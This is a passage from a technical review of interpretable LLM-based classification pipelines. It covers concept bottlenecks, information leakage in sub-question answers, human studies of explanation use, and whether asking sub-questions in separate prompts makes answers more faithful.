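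The adjusters took an average of 110 seconds per account with help and 123 without. Their confidence averaged 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. Only one of the 64 classifications was wrong, and it came from an adjuster who disagreed with the model's correct verdict. Since the adjusters made no mistakes without help, the study could not have found an improvement in accuracy. The paper reports no account on which the model misled an adjuster, so the pilot doesn't show whether adjusters would catch the model's errors.

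The paper reports a statistically significant result for speed, but the test is circular. The researchers divided the adjusters into the five who became faster with help and the three who became slower, then tested whether the two groups' changes in speed differed. The changes had to differ because the researchers had used them to form the groups. If the changes were noise, normally distributed around zero, sorting eight people this way would typically give a *t* statistic of around 3.6, and the paper reports 3.59. The paper reports no test for the difference that matters, 110 seconds against 123.

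Kenny and Shah acknowledge that the sample is small and that the verdict alone may have caused any benefit. Measuring what the factors add requires a group that sees only the verdict.

### How many factors people can read

SafetyAnalyst produces about 415 effects for a harmful prompt, and CHiLL's radiologist wrote 105 questions. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested much shorter lists on 125 paid online workers. The workers ticked the listed objects they could see in photographs of scenes, then used the resulting scores to guess which of four labels a model had given each photograph.

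| Concepts listed | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's label guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Workers missed more than a quarter of the objects even with eight on the list. With 32, they spent less time on each one (about 1.4 seconds instead of 2.2) and missed more. A fourth group, which saw ten example pictures for each label and no concepts, guessed the label correctly 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds. So the concepts added little to people's understanding of what the model would do.

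The researchers recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because of workers' preferences. When workers could choose between shorter lists and more accurate explanations, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The drop in recognition suggests the limit should be lower if people have to check every item. A radiologist would presumably recognise findings in a report more reliably than an online worker recognises a sconce in a bedroom, but 105 answers per report still looks like too many to check.

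People can read a very short list of weights well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight features of each flat and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, and those who saw all eight weights were the worst.

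### Do people decide better?

Understanding the model did not make people use it better. On ten ordinary flats, people who saw the two weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. They should have followed them more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were on average.

In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model after first making their own guess. If $u_1$ is the first guess, $u_2$ the revised guess and $m$ the prediction, the weight of advice is

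$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Displaying the two weights did not significantly change this measure either.

These people could see the factors but not change them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) also tested letting people correct the factors, with 705 non-expert participants. In one study, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each model used six concepts and was right about eight of the ten items each person saw.

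| Help | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement comes from seeing the verdict. Seeing the concepts as well adds another two to four points, but neither study found a significant overall difference between that and seeing the verdict alone. The bird study did find a significant difference after the researchers excluded the 35% of people who could change concepts but never did. The remaining participants classified 86% of birds correctly. They may simply have been more motivated, but the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, which Bogani and colleagues take as a sign that motivation isn't the whole explanation.

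They conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. People can more easily agree on whether a chest is striped than on whether a tone is "operational". If this applies to LLM pipelines, "Does the letter mention pain at rest?" is a better sub-question than "Does the case sound serious?", even if both predict equally well.

### Do people notice a wrong answer?

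Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in their experiments. Their model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the weights showed why the price was so high.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price before they saw the model's, and those with visible weights corrected the error just as well as the others did. In the fourth, visible weights again made people worse at correcting it. When a red message warned that the combination of rooms was unusual, people departed further from the bad prediction, and hiding the weights no longer made a significant difference.

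Both remedies would be easy to add to a questionnaire-based classifier. The cardiologist could record her own view of a letter before seeing the model's prediction, and a program could flag answer vectors that were rare in the training data. However, the facts about the flat were all correct, and the error came from the formula. An LLM pipeline can also go wrong because the extractor gave a false answer, which may be easier or harder to notice than a fault in the formula.

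Bogani and colleagues' results show how people handle false answers. In the email study, people changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Their changes were clearly not random, but they left at least two thirds of the errors in place. Changing a concept did not make people's final classification more accurate in the email study. In the bird study, people classified 88% of the items correctly when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't.

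Seeing the concepts sometimes helped people even when they couldn't change them. When the email model's verdict was wrong, 68% of people's classifications were right if they saw fixed concepts, compared with 55% if they saw only the verdict. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.047), and the bird study found no significant difference. The email result is the opposite of what happened with the flats. Perhaps six coloured boxes are less distracting than a column of weights, or perhaps a visibly wrong box gives people a reason to doubt the verdict.

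Experts were better at correcting concepts, but this didn't help them much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images. A model showed them its prediction and 22 clinical concepts, which they could adjust with sliders. The model was right about seven of the images. Seven doctors made 93 changes in total, most of which maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts. Only 14 changes altered the model's prediction, and its predictions did not become more accurate overall. Doctors who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

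Corrections helped much more in Koh and colleagues' x-ray simulation. The dermatologists' results show why such a simulation can overestimate the benefit. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model did not depend much on the concepts the doctors chose to change. Doctors correct what looks medically important, but a correction has little effect if the final classifier gives that concept almost no weight. Showing each answer's contribution beside it might help people find the corrections that matter, though the experiments with flats are a reason not to show too many numbers.

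The paper also argues that making corrections protects doctors against trusting the model too much. On images where doctors made corrections, they agreed with the model's original verdict 65.6% of the time, close to its actual accuracy of 70%. On the other images, they agreed 81.8% of the time. But doctors probably make corrections when they already doubt the verdict, so agreement would be lower on those images even if correcting had no protective effect.

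The only experts were these twelve doctors and the eight adjusters. Neither study had enough participants to detect a modest improvement in decisions, and the dermatology study had no unaided group for comparison. The larger experiments show how ordinary people read and use a few factors. None of them used an LLM's answers to written sub-questions, so it is unknown how often a doctor or loan officer would notice a false "yes" in an answer vector.

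### Reasons an expert would recognise

Studies with experts are expensive, so some researchers instead measure whether an LLM's reasons are the kind an expert would give. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) call this expert alignment in *T-FIX* and treat it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. They worked with ten specialists on seven tasks, including predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each task, an LLM drafted criteria from the literature and the specialists revised them. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are at greater risk.

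GPT-5-mini then scores each explanation. It splits the text into claims, discards those that are irrelevant or unsupported, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim gets 1 for a full match with a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, including the discarded ones.

This favors short explanations over complete ones. An explanation that said only "the patient is 72" could score 1, even if it left out every other sign of sepsis. Adding three true observations that weren't on the specialists' list would lower the score to 0.25. An explanation with a high score therefore contains few reasons an expert would reject, but it may omit most of those an expert would want.

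The researchers tested six LLMs available in January 2026. Scores for explanations of politeness ratings were mostly above 0.75, while those for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. In 36 of 42 comparisons, explanations scored lower when the LLM was asked to break the task into sub-questions than when it was asked only for an answer and an explanation. This result is weak evidence about the pipelines described here, because the LLM made up its own sub-questions for each case and then wrote its own verdict. A fixed list written by an expert ensures that the expert's criteria appear in the answer vector, but the final classifier may still weight them differently than the expert would, as CHiLL's comparison with the radiologist's marks showed.

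Expert alignment had little or no correlation with accuracy on most tasks. Havaldar and colleagues infer that today's best LLMs do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. Their measure can't establish this, because it records only what an explanation mentions. An LLM could cite the patient's age after deciding on other grounds, or use the age without mentioning it.

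## Do the answers mean what the questions say?

An answer in an answer vector can also carry information that its sub-question doesn't ask for. If it does, the final classifier learns from that information too, but the explanation repeats only the question's wording, so it doesn't show what produced the answer.

### Severity under the name of breathlessness

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die within a year, and one sub-question is "Does the note mention breathlessness?" Of 1,000 patients, 200 are gravely ill. Half the notes in each group mention breathlessness. Gravely ill patients have a 30% risk of dying and the others 5%, whether or not their notes mention breathlessness. If a doctor answered the question for every note, 10% of the patients with a yes and 10% of those with a no would die, so the classifier would give her answers a weight of 0.

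Extractor A never misses a mention of breathlessness, but it gives 80 false yes answers, all for gravely ill patients. Extractor B also gives 80 false yes answers, but they are spread evenly over the notes that don't mention breathlessness.

| Extractor | Answer | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 580 | 74 | 12.8% |
| A | no | 420 | 26 | 6.2% |
| B | yes | 580 | 58 | 10.0% |
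| B | no | 420 | 42 | 10.0% |

Both extractors answer correctly for 92% of the notes, with the same precision and recall, so the usual comparison with doctors' answers shows no difference between them. But a logistic regression on A's answers gives breathlessness a weight of 0.80 and predicts death with an AUROC of 0.59, while one on B's answers does no better than chance (0.50). A hospital that chose the extractor with the better final predictions would choose A, solely because of the leakage.

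The hospital could detect the problem by splitting the errors by outcome. Among patients whose notes don't mention breathlessness, A answers yes for 24 of the 50 who died (48%) and 56 of the 450 who survived (12%). B answers yes for 16% of each group.

As in the atherosclerosis example, a correct intervention can make the prediction worse. If a doctor changes A's false yes to no for a gravely ill patient, the predicted risk falls from 12.8% to 6.2%, although the real risk is 30%. If she corrects all 80 false answers, the answers contain only what the question asks for, and the AUROC drops to 0.50 because the errors were all that made the predictions useful.

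### How much a decimal can carry

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage in a case where it looks impossible. They trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. A second network then predicted from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

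The first network had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. Its probabilities depended on how far an image lay from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so different digits tended to get different low values, and the second network learned which values went with which digits. Hiding the labels from the extractor is evidently not enough to prevent leakage, which matters for LLM pipelines because their extractors aren't given the labels either.

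Rounding the answers limits how much information can leak through them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) associates leakage with "soft" answers, which are probabilities, rather than "hard" answers, which are thresholded to yes or no. ICE-T's 243 possible answer vectors can carry just under 8 bits of information. Five probabilities rounded to two decimals have $101^5$ possible combinations, more than 10 billion, and can carry about 33 bits. With these probabilities, two patients with the same symptoms will rarely have the same vector, and the final classifier may use the difference. Logistic regression can use it only through one weight per answer, while an ensemble of decision trees can treat 0.03 differently from both 0.02 and 0.04.

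Hard answers can leak too, as extractor A shows. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. A long questionnaire also leaves plenty of room for leakage. CHiLL's 105 yes/no questions, for example, allow $2^{105}$ combinations of answers.

Leakage gets worse when an important question is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent concepts and a label that was positive if at least two of them were present. A network with slots for only two of the concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999, although the true values of those two allow only 0.875. Its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third. The researchers had trained the whole network to predict the label, which encourages leakage. A prompted LLM isn't trained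 that way, so the effect is probably weaker there.

### Honest uncertainty or a hint about the outcome?

CHiLL predicted better with probabilities than with yes/no answers on every task, and there are two possible reasons. If a radiologist writes that the heart is "at the upper limit of normal", a probability of 0.47 for an enlarged heart reflects real uncertainty, and rounding it to "no" discards relevant information. But the probability might also be 0.47 because the rest of the report sounds alarming, and that would improve the predictions too.

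*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft answers add about the label once the hard answers are known. This measure would count both cases as leakage. Suppose half of the hearts "at the upper limit of normal" really are enlarged. An answer of 0.5 then predicts heart disease better than a "no", but it only conveys how likely the heart is to be enlarged, which is what the question is about. Mahinpei and colleagues treat a gap between soft and hard answers as a sign that the questions may need revision, which seems a safer use of the comparison.

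A hospital could distinguish between the two explanations by asking several doctors to answer each sub-question for a few hundred notes. The share who say yes indicates how ambiguous the note is on that point. The hospital would train one final classifier on these shares and another on the shares plus the extractor's probabilities. If the probabilities still improved the predictions, they would probably contain something other than uncertainty about the answers. But five doctors can produce only six different shares, so the LLM's probabilities might just be a finer measure of the same ambiguity. The doctors' own answers might also leak.

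A more direct test would be to keep every sentence about breathing in a note and replace the rest with text about a healthier patient. The answer to "Does the note mention breathlessness?" should stay the same. The wording matters because other parts of the note are relevant to "Is the patient breathless?" A patient who needs oxygen is probably breathless, even if nobody wrote it down.

The easiest test is modeled on the experiment with the digits. Someone chooses a topic that no note mentions, such as parrots, confirms this with a text search, and asks the extractor about it. Every hard answer should be "no." If the probability of "yes" still predicts death, the extractor's probabilities carry information unrelated to the question. This would show that leakage occurs, but not how much of the gain from probabilities it explains.

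### Machine answers compared with reference answers

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when concept labels come from a model instead of people. It tests three published designs, using only image data. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which detects a described object in an image. The paper also tests an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the datasets' own labels.

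Their fifth model is the closest to an LLM questionnaire. LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, answers a yes/no question about each concept, and a smaller network learns to reproduce the answers. The table compares the labels from the three sources with the reference labels. Each cell gives precision, then recall, both averaged over the concepts.

| Source of labels | Artificial shapes (42 concepts) | Celebrity faces (39 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) |
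|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Agreement is worst for the shapes, although a person could easily see whether a floor is red. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial scenes look too different from the models' training images. They also note that larger models might do better.

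LLaVA's results for birds and faces are hard to interpret because its prompt begins by naming the correct class of the image. Koh and colleagues, who prepared the bird data, gave each species a fixed list of concepts, so LLaVA could have answered from the species name without using the image. For faces, the class is the person's gender, so LLaVA was apparently given the gender before answering questions about lipstick and goatees. In the hospital example, this would be like telling the extractor that the patient died and then asking whether the note mentions breathlessness.

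Debole and colleagues measure leakage by checking whether seemingly irrelevant concepts predict the label too well:

1. They calculate how strongly each concept's reference values correlate with the label and put the least correlated concept first.
2. They train a linear classifier to predict the label from the first concept's reference values, and another to predict it from the values that the model assigned to the same concept. They compare the two F1 scores on test data.
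3. They repeat this with the first two concepts, then the first three, until they have included all $k$.
4. They average the model's lead over the $k$ comparisons, counting it as 0 wherever the reference values do better. They divide the result by the largest average lead that was possible.

With $F_\ell^{\text{model}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ for the two scores on the first $\ell$ concepts, the measure is

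$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\left(F_\ell^{\text{model}} - F_\ell^{\text{ref}},\, 0\right)}{1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_\ell^{\text{ref}}}.$$

Suppose there are three concepts. The reference values score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 as the concepts accumulate, and the model's values score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85. The model's leads are 0.20, 0.15 and 0, which average 0.117. The reference scores average 0.667, so the largest possible average lead is 0.333, and LEAK is 0.117 divided by 0.333, or 0.35. The order of the concepts matters because the first few reference values contain little information about the label. If the model's values for the same concepts predict the label well, they must contain other information.

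On the faces, the bottleneck trained on reference labels and the one trained on LLaVA's answers both predicted gender with an F1 of 0.95, but LEAK was 0.41 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The prompt that revealed the class may well explain the difference. The 0.99 is puzzling because, by the formula, classifiers using only some of the concepts would need an average F1 of at least 0.99, which is higher than the full model's 0.95. Even the LEAK of 0.41 shows that training on careful labels does not prevent leakage.

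A low score is not proof that the concepts are sound, since LEAK measures how much the values say about the label and ignores what kind of information it is. On the birds, LF-CBM had a LEAK of only 0.01 and identified species almost as well as the bottleneck trained on reference labels (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69). Yet its concepts matched the reference far less well, with 0.25 against 0.91 on the paper's concept score. The true concepts identify the species completely, so the model's values could rarely beat them, whatever those values contained. (The paper describes the concept score as an AUROC, but many of its values are far below 0.5, the score for guessing, so they are best read as a rough ranking.)

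Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage for one concept at a time:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{model}}}{U}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty about the label (its entropy), $U_{\text{true}}$ is the uncertainty left after learning the concept's true value, and $U_{\text{model}}$ is the uncertainty left after learning the model's value instead. For breathlessness, extractor B scores 0 and extractor A scores 0.019. Although A's score is less than 2% of the uncertainty, it accounts for the entire weight of 0.80. A second formula measures how much the concepts reveal about one another beyond their real correlation. This excess could also arise if an LLM's answers influence each other.

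In Moreau and colleagues' main test, which at least includes text, their model sorts news items, each with an abstract and a photograph, into categories. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more than the others. However, the "true" values come from a program that compares numerical representations of the abstract and the photograph with those of the concept's name. If these values already leak, the formula counts that leakage as part of the concept. Applying the formula to an LLM questionnaire would require people's answers as the reference.

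### Is some leakage worth having?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it, mainly because real sets of concepts are incomplete. Even when every concept in the set is known, the input usually contains more information about the label, and a model that can't use it will predict worse. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a bottleneck with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%.

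He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed numbers contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. The second, localisation, is that the information a concept adds about the label stays in that concept's own value, where an expert can correct it. To encourage both, he also runs the model during training with every concept set to its true value and penalises the resulting errors.

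The model trained this way became more accurate when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts, though he acknowledges that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections. It also recognised the concepts about as well as the bottleneck with minimal leakage. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 4.5 for two bottlenecks with minimal leakage that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra training, the model shared 2.0 with the bottleneck.

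This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always spoil interventions, but weaker evidence about explanations. A number's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, and the 500 unnamed numbers have no fixed range, so together they could decide the outcome even if each has a small weight. An explanation that mentioned only wing colour and size would then omit most of what produced the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a less accurate model restricted to the same concepts wouldn't explain more. That is reasonable if the user knows how much is missing, but they can't tell this from the overlap between the weights.

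For a questionnaire, his argument is a reason to give the classifier the missing information as a separate input. If the hospital added a question that measured severity correctly, severity would appear in the explanation instead of breathlessness. If nobody could express the missing information as a question, the hospital could add the LLM's overall rating of the patient's risk. A doctor still couldn't check that rating, but its contribution would show how much the decision depended on it. Alternatively, the hospital could train the final classifier on doctors' answers. Breathlessness would then get its correct weight of 0, but the classifier would lose the predictive value that came from leakage.

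Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (October 2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, corrected this defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They proved that the two conditions do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly, yet correcting the concept increases the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. In these cases, the final classifier has learned to combine the model's concept value with the unnamed numbers, and changing one without the other disrupts the combination. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

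They are especially concerned about partial corrections, since experts rarely check every concept. Even in a questionnaire without leakage, errors can cancel each other out. Suppose pneumonia and heart failure each add 1 to a score, the intercept is −0.5, and a positive score means "urgent". The patient has heart failure, but the extractor reports pneumonia instead. The score is 0.5, so the patient is correctly classified as urgent. If a doctor deletes the pneumonia but overlooks the heart failure, the score falls to −0.5 and the patient is wrongly classified as not urgent.

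Training with all the concepts corrected doesn't prevent partial corrections from making predictions worse, because it doesn't include partly corrected cases. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty that applies whenever one more correction makes the prediction worse. They report that using both measures substantially reduces the harm from partial corrections while preserving accuracy. A hospital could check for the problem without any new training, using notes for which doctors have already answered the questions. It would replace the extractor's answers with the doctors' one at a time, in random order, and recalculate the predictions after each change.

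### Trying the answers in a fixed rule

Another way to test whether answers mean what their questions say is to use them in a rule that works only if they do. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues did this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using artificial images of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. A post-hoc bottleneck leaves an existing network unchanged and adds a layer that converts its internal numbers into named concepts. The researchers trained this layer on labels from different sources. They then identified the objects both with a classifier trained on the layer's output and with a fixed rule that would be right if every concept were right.

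| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained classifier correct | Fixed rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (another image model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal that some of the concepts were wrong. The fixed rule with Grounding DINO's concepts did little better than guessing among the 36 possible objects, even though 85% of the concept values were correct. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, so many of the correct values were presumably "no".

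Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's internal numbers. On a standard set of photographs with 100 classes, a classifier using these meaningless combinations predicted about as well as one using the same number of named concepts. With enough combinations, a classifier can recover most of the information in the original network. The researchers treat unfaithful concepts and leakage as separate problems, because either can occur without the other.

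The first row of the table shows that random errors in the labels do little damage, because they are unrelated to the images and the new layer can't learn to repeat them. The layer does learn systematic errors that depend on the image, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water. Extractors A and B differ in the same way, but a prompted LLM normally has no later layer to average out its errors. B's random errors leave the weight of breathlessness at 0, but where a weight isn't 0, a random false yes still adds a false reason to one patient's explanation.

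All these experiments used images, except those on Moreau and colleagues' news items and on the artificial data with three concepts. Their error rates are weak evidence of how well an LLM reads a medical note, where the answer is often written in plain words. The reasoning applies to medical notes more readily, because when an LLM reads the whole note, any part of it can affect any answer, and a final classifier trained on the outcome will use whatever helps predict it.

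The fixed-rule test would be easy to try on the n2c2 records, where the criterion for advanced heart disease requires two of four conditions. An LLM could answer one question about each condition, and a program could count the yes answers. If the count agreed with the labels much less often than a classifier trained on the same four answers, the likely explanations would be that the annotators didn't follow their own definition, that the LLM misreads one condition in a consistent way, or that its answers contain information the questions don't ask for. Reading the records on which the two methods disagree should show which it is.

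## Does asking the questions separately make the answers more faithful?

Butler and colleagues put all ten credit questions into one prompt, while CHiLL gave its extractor one question at a time. A single prompt is cheaper, but it lets earlier answers influence later ones, because an LLM computes each token from all the text before it, including its own answers. Suppose the heart clinic's extractor has answered yes to pain at rest and yes to an earlier heart attack. If the letter describes the tracing ambiguously, the extractor may now be more likely to report it as abnormal, because that fits an urgent case. In the worst case, the LLM computes a verdict while processing the letter and then generates answers that support it. The final classifier would recover that verdict from the answers, and the explanation would present one overall judgment as ten separate reasons.

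Separate prompts prevent one answer from affecting the next, but each prompt still has to include the letter. If the family doctor sounds worried throughout the letter, all ten answers may lean the same way, which is a form of leakage.

### Sub-questions in isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of getting an LLM to reason before it answers a multiple-choice question. One example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

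- With chain-of-thought prompting, the LLM reasons step by step in one continuous text and then chooses an answer.
- With sub-questions in one context, the LLM asks itself when each band formed and answers (1996 and 2004), all in the same text.
- With sub-questions in separate contexts, each sub-question goes into a new prompt that contains neither the original question nor its answer choices. The LLM sees the original question again only when it writes the sub-questions and when it combines the answers.

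The experiments used 300 questions from each of four public datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The only LLM tested was a 2023 model with the same base model as Claude 1.3.

Nobody can observe an LLM's true reasoning, so the researchers tested for signs of unfaithfulness. In one test, they had the LLM insert a mistake into one step of its reasoning and rewrite the steps after it. In another, they cut the reasoning short. If the final answer stays the same in either case, the LLM probably didn't rely on the reasoning. In two other tests, they tried to bias the LLM, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct choice in every example in the prompt. The reasoning they checked never mentioned these influences, so a drop in accuracy means the reasoning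 left out part of what produced the answer.

| Measure, averaged over the four datasets | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion, in points | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
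| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is "A", in points | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the mistake test comes from writing the reasoning as questions and answers. Answering the questions in separate contexts adds only another five points. Part of the improvement may also reflect how much each step matters, since a wrong founding date reverses the answer about the two bands, while a wrong sentence in a long chain of thought may be irrelevant.

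The protection against wrong suggestions, however, comes entirely from answering the sub-questions separately. When the LLM answered them in one context, it was more susceptible to wrong suggestions than when it used chain-of-thought reasoning. But separation lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because the LLM sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. A fixed questionnaire avoids that problem, because a person can check in advance that each question makes sense alone.

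These results apply only partly to a questionnaire with a final classifier. In the experiment, the LLM could ignore its sub-answers when it chose the final answer. The answers are a logistic regression's only input, so the mistake and shortening tests measure a problem that this pipeline doesn't have. The suggestion test is more relevant, but separation helped there because the sub-question prompts left out the suggestion. That was possible because a question like "When did Paramore form?" can be asked without any other text. "Does the letter mention pain at rest?" has to be asked with the letter, so if the family doctor wrote "I am sure this is urgent", that sentence would be in all ten prompts.

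### One impression behind several scores

Human examiners who like an essay tend to give it high marks for grammar, argument and structure alike. Researchers call this influence of a general impression the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in 12 LLMs, including versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova. Each LLM scored 977 Portuguese school essays, rating all five competencies in a single call.

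Good essays deserve high marks on all five competencies, so a correlation between the marks is not by itself evidence of a halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The halo is the average correlation between the model's prediction errors on different competencies. It is high when an LLM that marks an essay's grammar higher than the model predicts also tends to mark its argument higher than predicted.

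The average halo was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across the LLMs. Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper models rescore 125 of the essays, with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This is direct evidence that a joint prompt makes answers more alike and that separate prompts remove about half of the effect. The remaining half would be expected if the essay itself also creates an overall impression.

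Sunkavalli added the separate-call experiment after the planned study and describes it as exploratory. The prompts also did not let the model reason before giving scores, and reasoning might change the effect. Giving a mark for argument takes more judgement than answering whether a letter mentions a heart attack, so the halo effect may be smaller in a factual questionnaire.

Human examiners do not clearly show less halo than LLMs. On two sets of English essays that LLMs and trained examiners scored on the same traits, no LLM's halo exceeded the higher of the two examiners' halos. But the estimates depend heavily on which raters are included. The same examiners' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to people alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 with the LLMs included. A hospital should therefore compare joint and separate prompts on its own documents rather than rely on a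 published halo figure.

### Are separate answers more accurate?

A smaller halo doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on checking whether chatbot replies met the items on a checklist, such as a required format or topic. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on items the reply met and the accuracy on items it didn't. When the LLMs reasoned before answering, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one call per item and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, scored 77.4% and 69.9%.

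The test's design favoured separate calls, though. To find difficult items, Pan and colleagues had four LLMs judge whole checklists and kept only the items on which the models disagreed, so the dataset contains only cases where joint judging had already proved unreliable. For the easier part of the dataset, the reference labels came from LLMs that agreed after judging the disputed items again, one at a time. Two people checked 160 of the labels in the full dataset and agreed with 85% of them.

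In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used newer models and human labels, and found almost no difference in accuracy between joint and separate prompts. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,021 texts, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, with a total of 5,003 criteria. Overall, joint prompts were more accurate by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. For Luna and Gemini, the gain came from one set of learner essays. Without those essays, separate prompts were slightly more accurate for both models, but the differences could be due to chance.

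Many individual answers did change, however. Joint and separate prompts led to different verdicts on 24.3% of criteria for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Part of this is random variation, because sending identical joint prompts again for 106 of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts. After allowing for that variation, the researchers attribute changes in about 10% of verdicts to the prompt format for Luna and DeepSeek and 3.5% for Gemini. (The joint and separate runs were eight days apart, so a change in the hosted models could account for some of this.)

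As with BC-LLM's competing questions, two prompt formats can be equally accurate but give different reasons for a decision. If the formats make different mistakes on a tenth of the answers, the same patient can receive a different reason depending on the format. Neither study measured what the answers depended on. Comparing the final classifier's accuracy under each format wouldn't show which is more faithful either, because leakage can improve predictions.

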